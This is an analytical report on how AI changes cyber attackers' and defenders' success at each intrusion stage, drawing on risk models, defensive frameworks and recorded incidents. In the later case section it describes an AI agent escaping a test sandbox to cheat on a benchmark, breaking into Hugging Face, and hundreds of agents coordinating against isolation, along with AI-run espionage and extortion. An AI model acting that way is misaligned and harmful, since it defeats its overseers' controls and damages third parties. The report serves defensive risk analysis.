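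The low figure for the top tiers follows almost entirely from the assumptions. Anterola and colleagues assume that AI adds 10 to 20 per cent more attempts in the three lower tiers but only 2 to 5 per cent in the upper two. They also assume that the extra attempts at the top come from less skilled newcomers, who succeed at most 1 per cent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for existing attackers. If the newcomers succeeded as often as existing attackers, the top two tiers would add $3.6 billion instead of $0.25 billion.

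The calculation also leaves out how AI helps attempts that would have happened anyway. This matters a great deal for states, because a state service may run the same number of operations with AI and succeed at more of them. If AI made existing operations in the top two tiers a tenth more successful, yearly harm would rise by another $9 billion. The same improvement in the two lowest tiers would add $26 billion. Low-skill crime would still account for most of the harm, but the states' share would no longer look negligible.

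The baseline is uncertain as well. Anterola and colleagues chose the figures for each type of attack so that they add up to $500 billion, an outside estimate whose 90 per cent confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They acknowledge that the lowest tiers' large share of the total is a modelling choice. The $500 billion also excludes the theft of intellectual property, which is the main purpose of many spying operations.

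Other assumptions probably overstate the harm from the lower tiers. The 60 per cent success rate for AT3 comes from Mythos Preview's runs on The Last Ones, a cyber range with no defenders. The risk model also assumes defenders get no help from AI, although Anterola and colleagues believe defensive AI is most mature against phishing and common malware. If defensive AI cancelled three-quarters of the added harm in the two lowest tiers, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. They offer all these figures to illustrate the method and advise against using them to decide whether to release an AI model.

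### Who gains most

The NCSC's 2024 ratings for deception and Murray and colleagues' result for phishing both suggest that AI helps novices most. CSIS argues instead that mid-level attackers gain most, and cites CrowdStrike's judgement that moderately resourced groups are highly likely to benefit more than others. CrowdStrike's examples are North Korea and the Akira ransomware group, which has attacked more than 250 organisations. Such groups know enough to check and use what AI produces, but used to lack the resources to match the speed and scale of the best operators. CSIS thinks the gap between mid-level and elite attackers is narrowing, because Russia and China have so far only used AI to refine abilities they already had.

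The two views can both be right, because they may use different measures. Here are some invented figures for completed intrusions in a year:

| Attacker | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Extra intrusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One novice | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 0.9 |
| One ransomware group | 24 | 72 | 3 | 48 |
| One state service | 50 | 60 | 1.2 | 10 |

The novice has the largest ratio and the ransomware group has the most extra intrusions, but a thousand such novices would add 900 intrusions together. One of the state's ten extra intrusions might also do more damage than all the others combined. Reporting only the ratio will direct attention to novices, regardless of how much harm they do.

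A third view is that the advantage goes to whoever can build good orchestration around a model. Singer and colleagues' results support this, since the same model did far better with their Incalmo software than with the older set-ups. The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, from May 2025, likewise judged that only highly capable states had the money, data and expertise to use AI's full potential in advanced operations in the near term. It expected fully automated advanced attacks to remain unlikely until 2027 and skilled people to stay involved.

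That advantage may not last, because attackers can now get the orchestration ready-made. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026. The attackers combined frameworks that security specialists had written for authorised tests with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agency said the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, so the uplift it saw was mainly in speed, scale, persistence and cost. The newest models also need less orchestration from people. On Zero Energy, for example, the Astra models built and repaired their own tools.

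CSIS's argument has a similar problem. The middle groups' advantage over novices depends on AI making mistakes that only a trained person can spot, and that skill matters less as models correct more of their own mistakes. An established group would still have its launderers, negotiating experience and reputation for handing over working decryption keys, none of which a novice can get from a model.

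### Victims who were not worth attacking

Even with a separate table for each attacker, the estimates can be wrong if the analyst assumes that AI doesn't change which victims attackers choose. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* focuses on what it calls trailing-edge organisations, which depend on old software, have few security staff and install patches slowly. They are common; the paper cites a British government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40 per cent used two-factor authentication, and 19 per cent had given staff any security training in the past year.

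Many of these organisations seem to have assumed that nobody would bother to attack them, and the paper argues that they were largely right. Attacks needed skilled people, who were scarce and could often earn a good living legally, and the risk of prison put off some of the rest. There were more vulnerable companies than attackers had time for. If AI replaces much of that labour, more of the companies with weak defences will be attacked and lose money.

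The break-even calculation for ransomware applies to these victims too. If the average attack on a print shop brings in $1,500 and costs $4,000 in labour, it loses money, but it becomes profitable once AI cuts the cost to $800.

A profitable victim may still be safe if attackers have more profitable ones. Suppose a ransomware crew earns $9,000 a day attacking larger companies and $750 a day attacking print shops. If AI makes both kinds of attack ten times as fast, the figures rise to $90,000 and $7,500, and the crew still prefers larger companies. It will turn to print shops only when it runs out of larger companies it can break into. A novice who can't break into larger companies will attack print shops from the start. The threat to weakly defended organisations therefore depends heavily on how many new attackers AI brings in, which is one of the hardest numbers to estimate.

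Better defence could protect these organisations, but only if they invest in it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites a model by Garfinkel and Dafoe, who found that extra investment on both sides tends to favour attackers when spending is low and defenders when it is high. A defender who spends enough can find nearly every flaw in a system that doesn't change. A large technology company may spend that much, but a print shop is unlikely to. In May 2025 the NCSC expected a similar divide between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large number that don't.

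The attacks of autumn 2026 fit this argument. Martin reports that they affected organisations in several sectors and that none of the weaknesses involved was new. The NCSC's *Cyber chief*, from November 2026, blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed to AI that finds and exploits longstanding weaknesses. Neither account shows that the victims would have been unprofitable to attack a year earlier, which is the part of the argument that most needs evidence.

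A change of victims can also distort the estimate for each stage. Suppose attackers get into 10 per cent of the well-run companies they try and 30 per cent of the badly run ones. At first, four-fifths of their targets are well run, so they succeed 14 per cent of the time. AI then makes small, badly run companies worth attacking, until four-fifths of the targets are badly run. The success rate rises to 26 per cent, although AI hasn't made entry any easier at either kind of company. An analyst who compares the two averages would conclude that AI had nearly doubled attackers' success at initial access. To avoid this, the analyst has to estimate the success rate for each kind of victim separately, and count the change in targets as a change in the number of attempts.

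## Estimating what AI gives defenders at each stage

AI can make a weakly defended company worth attacking, but the company can also use AI to defend itself. To estimate how much this helps, an analyst has to compare the same company with and without defensive AI, while holding its attackers constant. Defensive AI may lower attackers' success rate at some stage, give them less time to work, or reduce the damage when they succeed. Security teams don't organise their work by attack stage, so the analyst also needs a way to connect their tasks to the stages.

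### Two maps of defensive work

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary Cybersecurity Framework for organisations of any size. In version 2.0, NIST (2024) sorts security work into six functions:

- Govern: setting strategy, policy and responsibilities, and checking that people follow them.
- Identify: knowing what the organisation owns, who supplies it and what risks it runs.
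- Protect: using safeguards such as access controls, staff training and secure software.
- Detect: finding and analysing possible attacks.
- Respond: acting on an incident and containing it.
- Recover: restoring what the incident damaged.

The framework describes results but does not prescribe how to achieve them. MITRE's D3FEND catalogue lists technical countermeasures and links them to the attack techniques in ATT&CK. MITRE's *About the D3FEND Knowledge Graph Project* explains that security staff needed to know which threats a product's seller says it addresses, and also how the product addresses them and under what circumstances. The US National Security Agency paid for the work, and MITRE's sources included more than 500 patents from 2001 to 2018.

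ServiceNow's *MITRE D3FEND framework* counts over 200 countermeasures in seven categories. The right-hand column below matches them roughly to NIST's functions.

| D3FEND category | Purpose | Closest NIST function |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Understand the system and how it behaves | Identify |
| Harden | Reduce the weaknesses an attacker could use | Protect |
| Detect | Notice malicious activity | Detect |
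| Isolate | Contain threats and limit damage | Protect or Respond |
| Deceive | Lure attackers into a place the defender watches | Detect |
| Evict | Remove the attacker | Respond |
| Restore | Return the system to a better state | Recover |

D3FEND connects a countermeasure to an attack technique through the things they both act on, such as files, user accounts or network traffic. An analyst can use these links to find defences worth considering, but the links don't show how often a defence works. MITRE's *Network Isolation* calls them "inferred, experimental". They can also be slightly out of date. MITRE's *D3FEND UI Change Log* shows that D3FEND adopted ATT&CK version 19 in July 2026 and last updated its catalogue in August, two months before version 20 came out.

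NIST is also adapting its framework to AI. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft, applies the framework's six functions to three areas. "Secure" covers protecting an organisation's own AI systems, "Defend" using AI for defence, and "Thwart" resisting attackers who use it. Under Defend, they suggest uses such as sorting alerts, locking down systems automatically and deciding which systems to restore first. These are opportunities, not measured results, and Megas and colleagues advise organisations to keep checking whether the tools are mature enough. NIST held more working sessions on the profile in April and May 2026. The project's web page, *Cyber SI Profile*, now refers to "Super Intelligence" where the draft refers to AI, and lists the project as still reviewing comments.

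### Why the maps don't line up with the stages

Defensive work mostly lacks the rough order that an intrusion has. NIST advises organisations to work on all six functions of its Cybersecurity Framework at once. They should Govern, Identify, Protect and Detect continuously, and be ready to Respond and Recover whenever an incident happens.

The Govern function has no matching attack stage or D3FEND category, but it can determine whether the attacker or the defender wins, for instance when a company's own rules delay its response by 48 hours. AI can help managers find such problems by checking policies against how systems are set up. *NIST Releases Draft AI Guide for CSF Analysis* (Vance, 2026) describes draft NIST guidance on using AI for this kind of analysis and for risk governance. The guidance may help organisations do this work, but it doesn't show that the work prevents intrusions.

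Recover mostly starts after the attacker has succeeded, so it doesn't change the attacker's chance of completing any stage. Its effect belongs in the estimate of damage and, for ransomware, in the chance that the victim pays. An analyst who only multiplies the stages' chances of success would miss the benefit of an AI system that halves the time needed to rebuild a network.

Some stages need several kinds of countermeasure. To end an intruder's persistence, a company has to remove malicious software and cancel stolen passwords, which MITRE lists as separate countermeasures under *Evict*. MITRE lists issuing a new password under another category, *Restore*. In the cyber range experiment, a small defending model removed malicious software but left the passwords unchanged, and the attacker still captured most of the machines.

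A single control can also act on several stages. Network segmentation divides a network into parts and restricts the traffic between them. D3FEND puts it in a group called Network Isolation, which MITRE links to attack techniques under 12 of ATT&CK's 15 tactics. The group's fifteen entries include some very different controls, such as email filtering, so segmentation alone probably affects fewer tactics. MITRE's *Network Segmentation (M1030)*, a narrower list, still covers stages from entry to impact. It recommends separating internet-facing servers from the rest of the network, restricting the routes to critical systems, limiting outgoing traffic, and keeping the defenders' monitoring tools on a separate network, where an intruder is less able to see or disrupt them.

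### Two ways in and one way through

A defence at a later stage can be worth more than one at the entrance, because every route into a network may lead to that stage. Suppose attackers can get into the packaging company by deceiving an employee or by using an unpatched flaw. Each method works 40 per cent of the time, independently of the other, and the attackers can try both. Both fail 36 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6), so the attackers get in 64 per cent of the time. Once in, they spread to the servers in 60 per cent of cases, and once on the servers, they steal or encrypt the files in half of cases.

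| What the company does | Entry | Lateral movement | Impact | Overall success | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64% | 60% | 50% | 19.2% | |
| Closes one way in | 40% | 60% | 50% | 12% | 38% |
| Halves lateral movement | 64% | 30% | 50% | 9.6% | 50% |
| Does both | 40% | 30% | 50% | 6% | 69% |

Completely closing one of the two ways in helps the company less than halving the attackers' success rate at lateral movement, because they can still use the other. The difference grows with the number of routes. With four routes that each work 40 per cent of the time, attackers get in 87 per cent of the time. Closing one route lowers that to 78 per cent, a relative fall of 10 per cent, while halving the success rate at lateral movement still halves the attackers' overall chance of success.

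Real companies can't always count on this advantage. An attacker who steals data straight from an exposed business application never has to spread, so stopping lateral movement does nothing against that attack. An intruder who got in by deceiving an employee and was thrown out may also return through the unpatched flaw, with a fresh chance at every later stage. With that second try, the attackers' overall chance of success is about 23 per cent. Closing one way in lowers it by 47 per cent and halving lateral movement lowers it by 48 per cent, so the two defences are almost equally effective.

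Analysts can undercount or double-count the effect of a control that acts on two stages. If segmentation halves the chance that lateral movement succeeds, and also makes files harder to copy out so that the last stage works 40 per cent of the time instead of 50, the intruder's overall chance of success falls by 60 per cent. An analyst who counts only the effect on lateral movement would report a fall of 50 per cent. But 60 per cent would be too high if the extra failures in the last stage came from intruders who never reached the file servers, because the analyst has already counted those as failures to spread.

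Segmentation is also much older than modern AI, so the company can't count the whole fall as uplift. AI might help its staff work out which machines need to communicate, so they can separate the others without stopping production. If they would have finished in a year without AI, but finish in three months with it, the uplift is nine months of better protection.

### The evidence, stage by stage

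Many published figures on defensive AI come from companies describing their own tools. The World Economic Forum's *Empowering Defenders* (2026), produced with the consultancy KPMG, collects case studies of this kind and sorts them by NIST function. The figures for Accenture, KPMG and Rubrik in the table below come from these case studies.

| Attack stage | NIST function | D3FEND category | What AI can do | Best evidence |
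|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Identify | Model | Find exposed systems before attackers do | Company claim only: Accenture checks a website in under 1 minute instead of 15 |
| Preparation | Identify, Protect | Harden | Find flaws and help to patch them | One maintainer's test: a minor flaw and four false alarms in curl. Company claim: a year of testing in three weeks at Palo Alto Networks |
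| Initial access | Protect, Detect | Harden, Isolate, Detect | Spot false messages and suspicious logins | Survey of use, not effect: 52% of organisations use AI to detect phishing |
| Persistence | Respond | Evict | Remove malicious software and cancel stolen passwords | Experiment: partial clean-up, and the attacker still captured 11 of 13 machines |
| Privilege escalation and lateral movement | Protect, Detect, Respond | Harden, Isolate, Detect, Deceive | Watch for intruders and cut off machines | Experiments: captured machines fell from 16 to 0 in one network and from 11 to about 6 in another |
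| Any stage inside the network | Detect, Respond | Detect | Sort alerts and investigate them | Comparison of organisations: breaches about 80 days shorter with heavy use of AI. Company claims only for single tools, such as 25% more efficiency at KPMG |
| Impact | Respond, Recover | Isolate, Restore | Stop data leaving and rebuild systems | Survey: average recovery fell from five weeks to three, with AI's share unknown |
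| None | Govern | None | Check policies and review designs | Company claim only: Rubrik halved the time for security reviews |

The lateral movement experiments provide the strongest evidence of an effect on attackers, because they compared the same attack with and without defending agents. But the figure for the second network only counts captured machines. Capturing six machines instead of eleven doesn't halve an attacker's chance of success if the valuable database is on one of the six.

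Evidence on recovery is weaker still. The Sophos survey behind the figures of five and three weeks compares different organisations in different years. More of them could restore from backups by 2026, which would shorten recovery with or without AI.

### What the company figures measure

Accenture had more than 100,000 internet-facing sites to check. One person would need 25,000 hours, or about 14 working years, at 15 minutes per site, and less than a year at one minute per site. That saving is plausible, but without AI the company would probably have checked only a small sample, so in practice AI lets it check every site. The value of checking them all depends on how many serious weaknesses the tool found and how many the company fixed, and Accenture gives neither number.

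The other cases have similar gaps. Microsoft cut some forensic investigations from hours to minutes with a tool that searches documents such as legal disclosures and hosting companies' records. That helps investigators studying a criminal group, but a security team facing a live intruder needs answers from its own network. KPMG reports a 25 per cent rise in "operational efficiency", which it doesn't define, from a tool that answers analysts' questions about known attackers. Rubrik reports three times the coverage and more accurate findings from AI that reviews the design of its products. None of the four companies reports how many attacks failed because of its tool.

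The 80-day figure comes closer to measuring an outcome. The World Economic Forum reports that organisations using AI extensively in security shortened breaches by about 80 days and saved $1.9 million per breach on average. But it finds that larger companies with more money and technical skill adopt AI more, and they might have contained intruders sooner even without AI.

An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose well-staffed companies take 180 days to deal with a breach and poorly staffed ones take 280, and AI makes no difference to either. If nine-tenths of the AI users are well staffed but only a tenth of the others are, the AI users average 190 days and the others 270. None of that 80-day gap comes from AI. The true figures may be very different, but the comparison alone can't rule out that staffing explains the gap.

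Even if AI caused the whole reduction, the figure is more encouraging for a company worried about spies than for one worried about ransomware. Ransomware crews often finish within days, so a saving of 80 days must come mainly from intruders who stay for months, such as spies, or from the work that follows an attack.

Anyone making the estimate also has to work out how much the staff time saved reduces the time attackers have. In the earlier example, a defender needs four hours on average to detect an intruder and another 20 to respond. A tool that makes its analysts 25 per cent faster would cut detection to 3.2 hours at best. In the race model, an attack that takes ten hours would then succeed 65 per cent of the time instead of 66. If managers instead approved some responses in advance and cut the 20 hours to two, the same attack would succeed 19 per cent of the time. The tool may still be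 worth paying for, since faster analysts can handle more cases, but most of the company's delay is in responding.

### From sorting alerts to disconnecting machines

Security tools raise far more alerts than staff can investigate, and sorting them is one of the most promising uses of defensive AI. Suppose a security firm watches 200 small companies and gets 1,000 alerts a week, of which two come from real intruders. Its staff have time to investigate 300. If they choose at random, they find on average 30 per cent of the alerts from real intruders.

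An AI tool then flags 95 per cent of the real alerts and only 2 per cent of the false ones. That leaves about 22 alerts a week. The staff can easily check all of these, so they now find 95 per cent of the real alerts. By this measure the firm is now more than three times as good at detection.

The same tool would be far less impressive if the firm let it disconnect machines by itself. Because so many alerts are harmless, about 20 of the 22 it flags are false, and only 9 per cent are real attacks. In most weeks it would disconnect about 20 machines that nobody had attacked.

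Whether that is acceptable depends on the machine. Let *p* be the chance that the alert is real, *L* the loss that disconnecting the machine prevents if it is, and *C* the cost of disconnecting it for nothing. Disconnecting it automatically pays if

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

Suppose stopping a real intruder at this point saves the packaging company $300,000. If disconnecting a clerk's laptop by mistake costs $500 in lost work, the tool should disconnect it whenever the alert has more than a 0.2 per cent chance of being real. Disconnecting the order system's server by mistake costs $60,000 for a day's outage, so the chance there has to be above 17 per cent. If 9 per cent of alerts are real, the company should let the tool disconnect laptops on its own but require a person's approval before it disconnects the server.

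Li and Zhu (2025), in *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience*, recommend this kind of division, with AI agents handling routine responses and passing ambiguous or high-impact decisions to people. They also point out that disconnecting a machine at once isn't always best, because it lowers the immediate risk but may alert the intruder. If the intruder has compromised four other machines, the company might learn more by letting the intruder continue for a while in a controlled environment. The formula above leaves this out because it treats the machine as the intruder's only foothold.

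The National Academies warn that attackers could also exploit automated decisions. Someone who wanted to stop the packaging company's production, for example, might set off false alarms so that the company's own tool shuts down the servers. Megas and colleagues note that attackers can manipulate AI systems directly as well, which is a serious problem if a defending agent controls every machine. Suppose such an agent lowers an intruder's chance of spreading from 60 to 30 per cent, but one intruder in twenty takes control of the agent and, with it, the whole network. The overall chance of spreading is then 33.5 per cent, so the agent cuts it by 44 per cent instead of 50.

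### What slows defenders down

Attackers usually lose little if a new AI tool fails on a stranger's network, but defenders who try one on their own company's network risk stopping the business. The World Economic Forum sensibly advises companies to run structured pilots before full deployment, though attackers may already have the same models while companies are still testing.

A gain at one step may bring little benefit if the next step can't keep up, as with patching. Suppose the packaging company's eight IT staff can test and install 20 patches a month, and AI-driven searches for flaws raise the number of patches arriving each month from 20 to 60. The backlog then grows by 40 a month, however quickly AI writes each patch. The company needs help deciding which patches are urgent and testing them more than it needs to learn of more flaws.

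Defenders' use of AI is widespread but uneven. The World Economic Forum reports that 77 per cent of organisations use AI in cybersecurity, but 46 per cent use it to detect intrusions and 40 per cent to analyse user behaviour. The 77 per cent may therefore include many organisations that use AI for little more than filtering email. Smaller organisations, governments and charities tend to be behind because they lack money, skills and usable data. Applying results from Accenture or Microsoft to every victim would overestimate how well the average one can defend itself.

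Staff shortages give security teams a reason to use AI but also make it harder to use well. In 2025, 55 per cent of security teams said they had too few people and 53 per cent said they had too little money. AI should help by saving them time, and 88 per cent of teams say it does. But someone still has to install the tool, connect it to the company's systems and notice when it is wrong. The World Economic Forum also warns that people who rely on AI for too long lose the expertise they need when it fails, and suggests practising for AI failures. A team that saves ten hours a week and spends two of them practising gains only eight hours, but it is more likely to cope during an outage.

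### Knowing the network in advance

Defenders can study their own network for as long as they like, an advantage no attacker starts with. The World Economic Forum argues that AI helps them make better use of this advantage by combining public information about a flaw with private information about where the company uses the affected software and what depends on it.

At the packaging company, this could solve much of the patching problem. Of the 60 patches that arrive in a month, perhaps 12 fix software that an intruder could reach and use to get at the designs or the order book. If AI identifies those 12 correctly, the staff can install all of them and still have time for eight others. An outsider with the same AI model would have to find the same 12 flaws by probing, and might set off an alarm.

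The argument assumes that the company knows its network, and many don't. A forgotten server won't be in the records that the AI searches, and old diagrams may be wrong. The advantage is also temporary once an intruder is inside. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed only about 15 hours to learn its way through an unfamiliar network. An intruder may also find the company's network plans on the first file server they reach.

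Defenders still have one important advantage in preparation, because they do it once and it slows every later attacker. If the packaging company spends 30 working days separating its network and that adds two days to each intrusion, the first crew to attack loses much less time than the company spent. But the company doesn't have to repeat the work, and the next crew also loses two days, in a network it has never seen.

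The company can also use its knowledge of the network to make alarms more reliable. It can set up a decoy, such as a server that looks valuable but that no employee has any reason to open. An intruder exploring the network can't easily tell it from a real one. If half of the decoy's alarms are real, that is well above the 17 per cent that would justify disconnecting the order server automatically, and the company could let its tool do so at night, when nobody is there to ask.

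## Checking the estimates against recorded intrusions

Simulated networks and expert forecasts cannot establish what attackers achieve with AI against real organisations. By late 2026, investigators had published enough real cases to check a table of stages against them.

For each case, the analyst records which stages AI carried out, what people still did, how long the intrusion took, where it failed and what stopped it. Ideally, the analyst writes down the table's predictions first, because almost any outcome looks predictable afterwards. One case is enough to disprove an estimate that AI can't do something, but working out how often AI succeeds also requires counting the failures.

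### Four cases in one record

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* documents a campaign the company disclosed in November 2025. In July 2026 the Israeli security company Sygnia described a lone attacker who used AI to break into a cloud environment and demand money, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target*. In *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, Cruz, Bareil and colleagues (2026) at Unit 42, the threat-intelligence arm of Palo Alto Networks, describe a ransomware attack on a company's network. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) covers a July intrusion into the company's systems, which host AI models and datasets for the public.

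| Case | What AI did | What people did | Time | What failed or stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign | Most work from reconnaissance to packing up data | Set the strategy and directed the final download | – | Invented findings; Anthropic disrupted the campaign |
| Sygnia's lone attacker | Sped up research, tool-building and adapting to the victim's systems | Ran the operation and the extortion | About 72 hours | Accounts differ on whether the extortion succeeded |
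| Unit 42's ransomware attacker | Mapped the network, found passwords, gained rights, set up persistence | Set goals, made the main decisions, negotiated | Under 10 hours | A rule on code changes blocked planted backdoors |
| Hugging Face | Every stage | Set the test that the agent was taking | About 108 hours | Hugging Face removed the agent and rebuilt its servers |

### The espionage campaign

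Claude, Anthropic's model, broke the attack into small technical tasks and passed them to other Claude agents. Guru and colleagues report that it adapted to unexpected systems, used stolen credentials to spread through a victim's cloud network, and packaged tens of thousands of records.

The attackers, allegedly Chinese state hackers, targeted about 30 organisations but got into only a small number, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Claude handled 80 to 90 per cent of the work. If that figure is the share of human labour saved, the same staff could run five to ten times as many intrusions. But it may be the share of tasks, which would overstate the labour saved because an agent performs many tasks that a person would skip.

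The campaign is better evidence that AI increases attackers' throughput than that it raises their success rate, because a skilled group working by hand might also get into a few of 30 targets. eSecurity Planet's *Inside the First AI-Driven Cyber Espionage Campaign* adds that the model sometimes made things up, which limited its reliability and probably meant the attackers had to check its results.

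### Extortion in 72 hours and in ten

Both extortion cases suggest that AI saved the attackers a lot of time, but the size of the saving depends on a guess about how long the work would have taken without it. ThaiCERT's *Lone Hacker Uses AI to Successfully Breach AWS Cloud Environment* (2026) gives "several weeks" as the normal time for one person to do what the attacker in Sygnia's case did in 72 hours. The attacker was seven times as fast if that means three weeks, and 14 times as fast if it means six. Unit 42 estimates that the attack in its case, which took ten hours, would normally take around two weeks. That is about 34 times as long if it means two calendar weeks, but only eight times as long if it means ten eight-hour working days.

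The attacker in Sygnia's case used familiar methods against gaps in how the victim managed passwords and identities. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1586* describes an intrusion that spread from an internet-facing application to the victim's data stores. The attacker then showed that they could disrupt services, as leverage. OODA Loop's *Lone Attacker Uses AI to Breach AWS Cloud Environment in 72 Hours* reports that the attacker extorted the victim successfully, but ThaiCERT mentions only an attempt. An analyst therefore can't use the case to estimate how often victims pay.

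In the intrusion Unit 42 reported, the attacker got in through an exposed interface. AI agents then mapped the network, searched the company's code for passwords and gained full administrative rights, without using a previously unknown flaw. They read the output of each step and moved straight on to the next.

The agents also set up several overlapping ways of keeping access. This is evidence about persistence, which simulated networks hardly test. If a company has a 90 per cent chance of finding and removing each one, independently of the others, an intruder with one keeps access 10 per cent of the time, and an intruder with five keeps access 41 per cent of the time. Unit 42 advises companies to revoke passwords, end sessions and isolate accounts at the same time.

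The agents tried to plant backdoors in the files that configure the company's cloud systems, but strict rules on changing those files did stop them. Such rules don't have to react to an attacker, so working faster doesn't help the attacker get past them.

The attacker also used stolen keys to run the victim's own AI services at the victim's expense. Lohn had expected that attackers who use AI inside a network would risk alerting the defender, but requests to the victim's services blend in with normal traffic.

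### The agent that broke into Hugging Face

Bengio and colleagues knew of no fully autonomous attack in February 2026, but one occurred five months later. When Hugging Face first described the intrusion on 16 July, it knew that an AI agent had carried out every stage but not which model the agent ran on. The agent turned out to be OpenAI's, and *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that it had escaped from a test environment.

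OpenAI was testing the agent on ExploitGym, the benchmark of real software flaws. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the agent was trying to cheat. The agent had inferred that Hugging Face might store the solutions, and went to get them. It used a previously unknown flaw to escape, then got into Hugging Face through two weaknesses in how the company processes datasets.

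Hugging Face later reconstructed the agent's actions. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the number for each day:

| Date | Main activity | Actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | Escaping and setting up control | 3,779 | 21% |
| 10 July | Reconnaissance | 1,135 | 6% |
| 11 July | Spreading through servers and the network | 7,677 | 44% |
| 12 July | Internal network and source code | 3,892 | 22% |
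| 13 July | Copying out data, persistence, clean-up | 1,130 | 6% |

Two-thirds of the actions fell on the two days when the agent was mostly moving through internal systems. This shows that the agent could keep working through a real company's network for days, but not that those stages were the hardest, since an agent can issue hundreds of commands to solve an easy problem. The busiest day was a Saturday, and Hugging Face detected the intrusion early the following week. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day.

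Hugging Face also used AI, first to pick out the intrusion from its security alerts and then to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. Safeguards on commercial models had blocked this analysis because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face ran an open model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers. Estimates of defensive uplift should therefore consider whether a model's safeguards allow the work, as well as whether the model can do it.

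The case can't provide an uplift figure because there is no baseline. No criminal would have attacked Hugging Face for this reason, and few could have matched the resources. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that roughly 700 agents took part. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but they found a way to coordinate. The evidence is unusually good, though, because outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating.

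### Campaigns with a count of targets

We have at least a rough count of targets for three campaigns, so we can examine how often AI-assisted attacks work. The first is the 2025 espionage campaign. The second is a campaign that Unit 42 reconstructed from a Chinese-speaking attacker's exposed server. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) describes the third, and EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026) gives its numbers.

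| Campaign | Targets | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude, 2025 | About 30 | A small number of intrusions |
| Chinese-speaking attacker, 2026 | More than 460 | Data taken from 3 organisations, commands run on 11 other systems |
| August and September 2026 | At least 19 | Access or data retrieval at 10 |

The results can't be averaged into one success rate, and an analyst has to decide which stage counts as success before calculating any rate. For the Chinese-speaking attacker, IT Brew reports three confirmed successes, or less than 1 per cent of targets. Counting the 11 systems where the attacker ran commands raises the rate to about 3 per cent. For August and September the rate is about 53 per cent, but that figure combines getting in with retrieving data, and Unit 42 couldn't link all 25 operations to particular targets.

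The Chinese-speaking attacker's campaign is the most useful for estimating AI's effect on entry, because the same person attacked both through an AI agent and by hand. The confirmed successes came from the manual work. The agent searched for exposed systems, obtained public exploit code, and gave up on one product and moved to another, but all its attempts failed because the systems it found required a login or lacked a setting the exploit needed.

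Unit 42 estimates that the agent did hundreds of hours' worth of target selection in minutes. For this attacker, AI saved a lot of time in reconnaissance but had no confirmed success at entry. The AI and the person tried different flaws on different targets, so comparing their results isn't fair. Unit 42 also thinks the agent would have got into systems with weaker settings.

People still ran the August and September operations. In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, a Unit 42 review of campaigns that used autonomous agents, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) found that attackers used standard tools. The agents left distinct traces, which may make such campaigns easier for defenders to recognise.

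### What 832 banned accounts used AI for

Anthropic's study of banned accounts covers far more attackers, but in less detail. Guru and colleagues chose 832 accounts because they knew enough about each one to match its activity to ATT&CK, so the sample isn't random. They recorded 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and all fourteen tactics in the version of ATT&CK then in use.

| Use of AI | Share of accounts |
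|---|---|
| Developing malware and other capabilities | 69% |
| Disguising malicious files | 65% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 56% |
| Weakening the victim's defences | 55% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Lateral movement made up only 0.7 per cent of the observations. This is weak evidence that AI barely helps with it, because many of these attackers may never have got into a network where they could use such help. Each technique also seems to be counted roughly once per account, since there were about 17 observations per account and the median account used 16 different techniques. If so, an agent that moved between machines a hundred times added no more to the total than a person who asked about lateral movement once.

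Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points are for the threat the person poses, including intent and skill, up to 35 for how far the model could enable the harm, and up to 30 for actual or potential consequences. They add the three parts instead of multiplying them, so that someone who builds working malware still gets a high score when no victim is known. The score measures concern, so an analyst shouldn't treat it as a probability of success in a conjunctive chain model.

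Between the first and second halves of the year, the share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33 to 56 per cent. Use of AI also shifted towards work inside networks. Its use for looking up a victim's user accounts rose by 8.9 per cent and for automated copying of data by 6.2 per cent, while its use for developing capabilities fell by 12 per cent and for phishing by 8.6 per cent. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk.

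The 54 accounts that used AI for lateral movement scored an average of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. The scoring method may account for part of that gap, because it gives the most weight to activities of this kind.

### The time between stages

The spies who used Claude received the maximum risk score of 100, but they used 30 techniques across 13 tactics. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many techniques, and several low-risk accounts used more. Guru and colleagues conclude that orchestration set the spies apart. The spies' software let Claude carry out a step, interpret the result and choose the next one. Anthropic attributes the attack partly to models' ability to work in loops, chain tasks and use software tools, which were absent or much weaker a year earlier.

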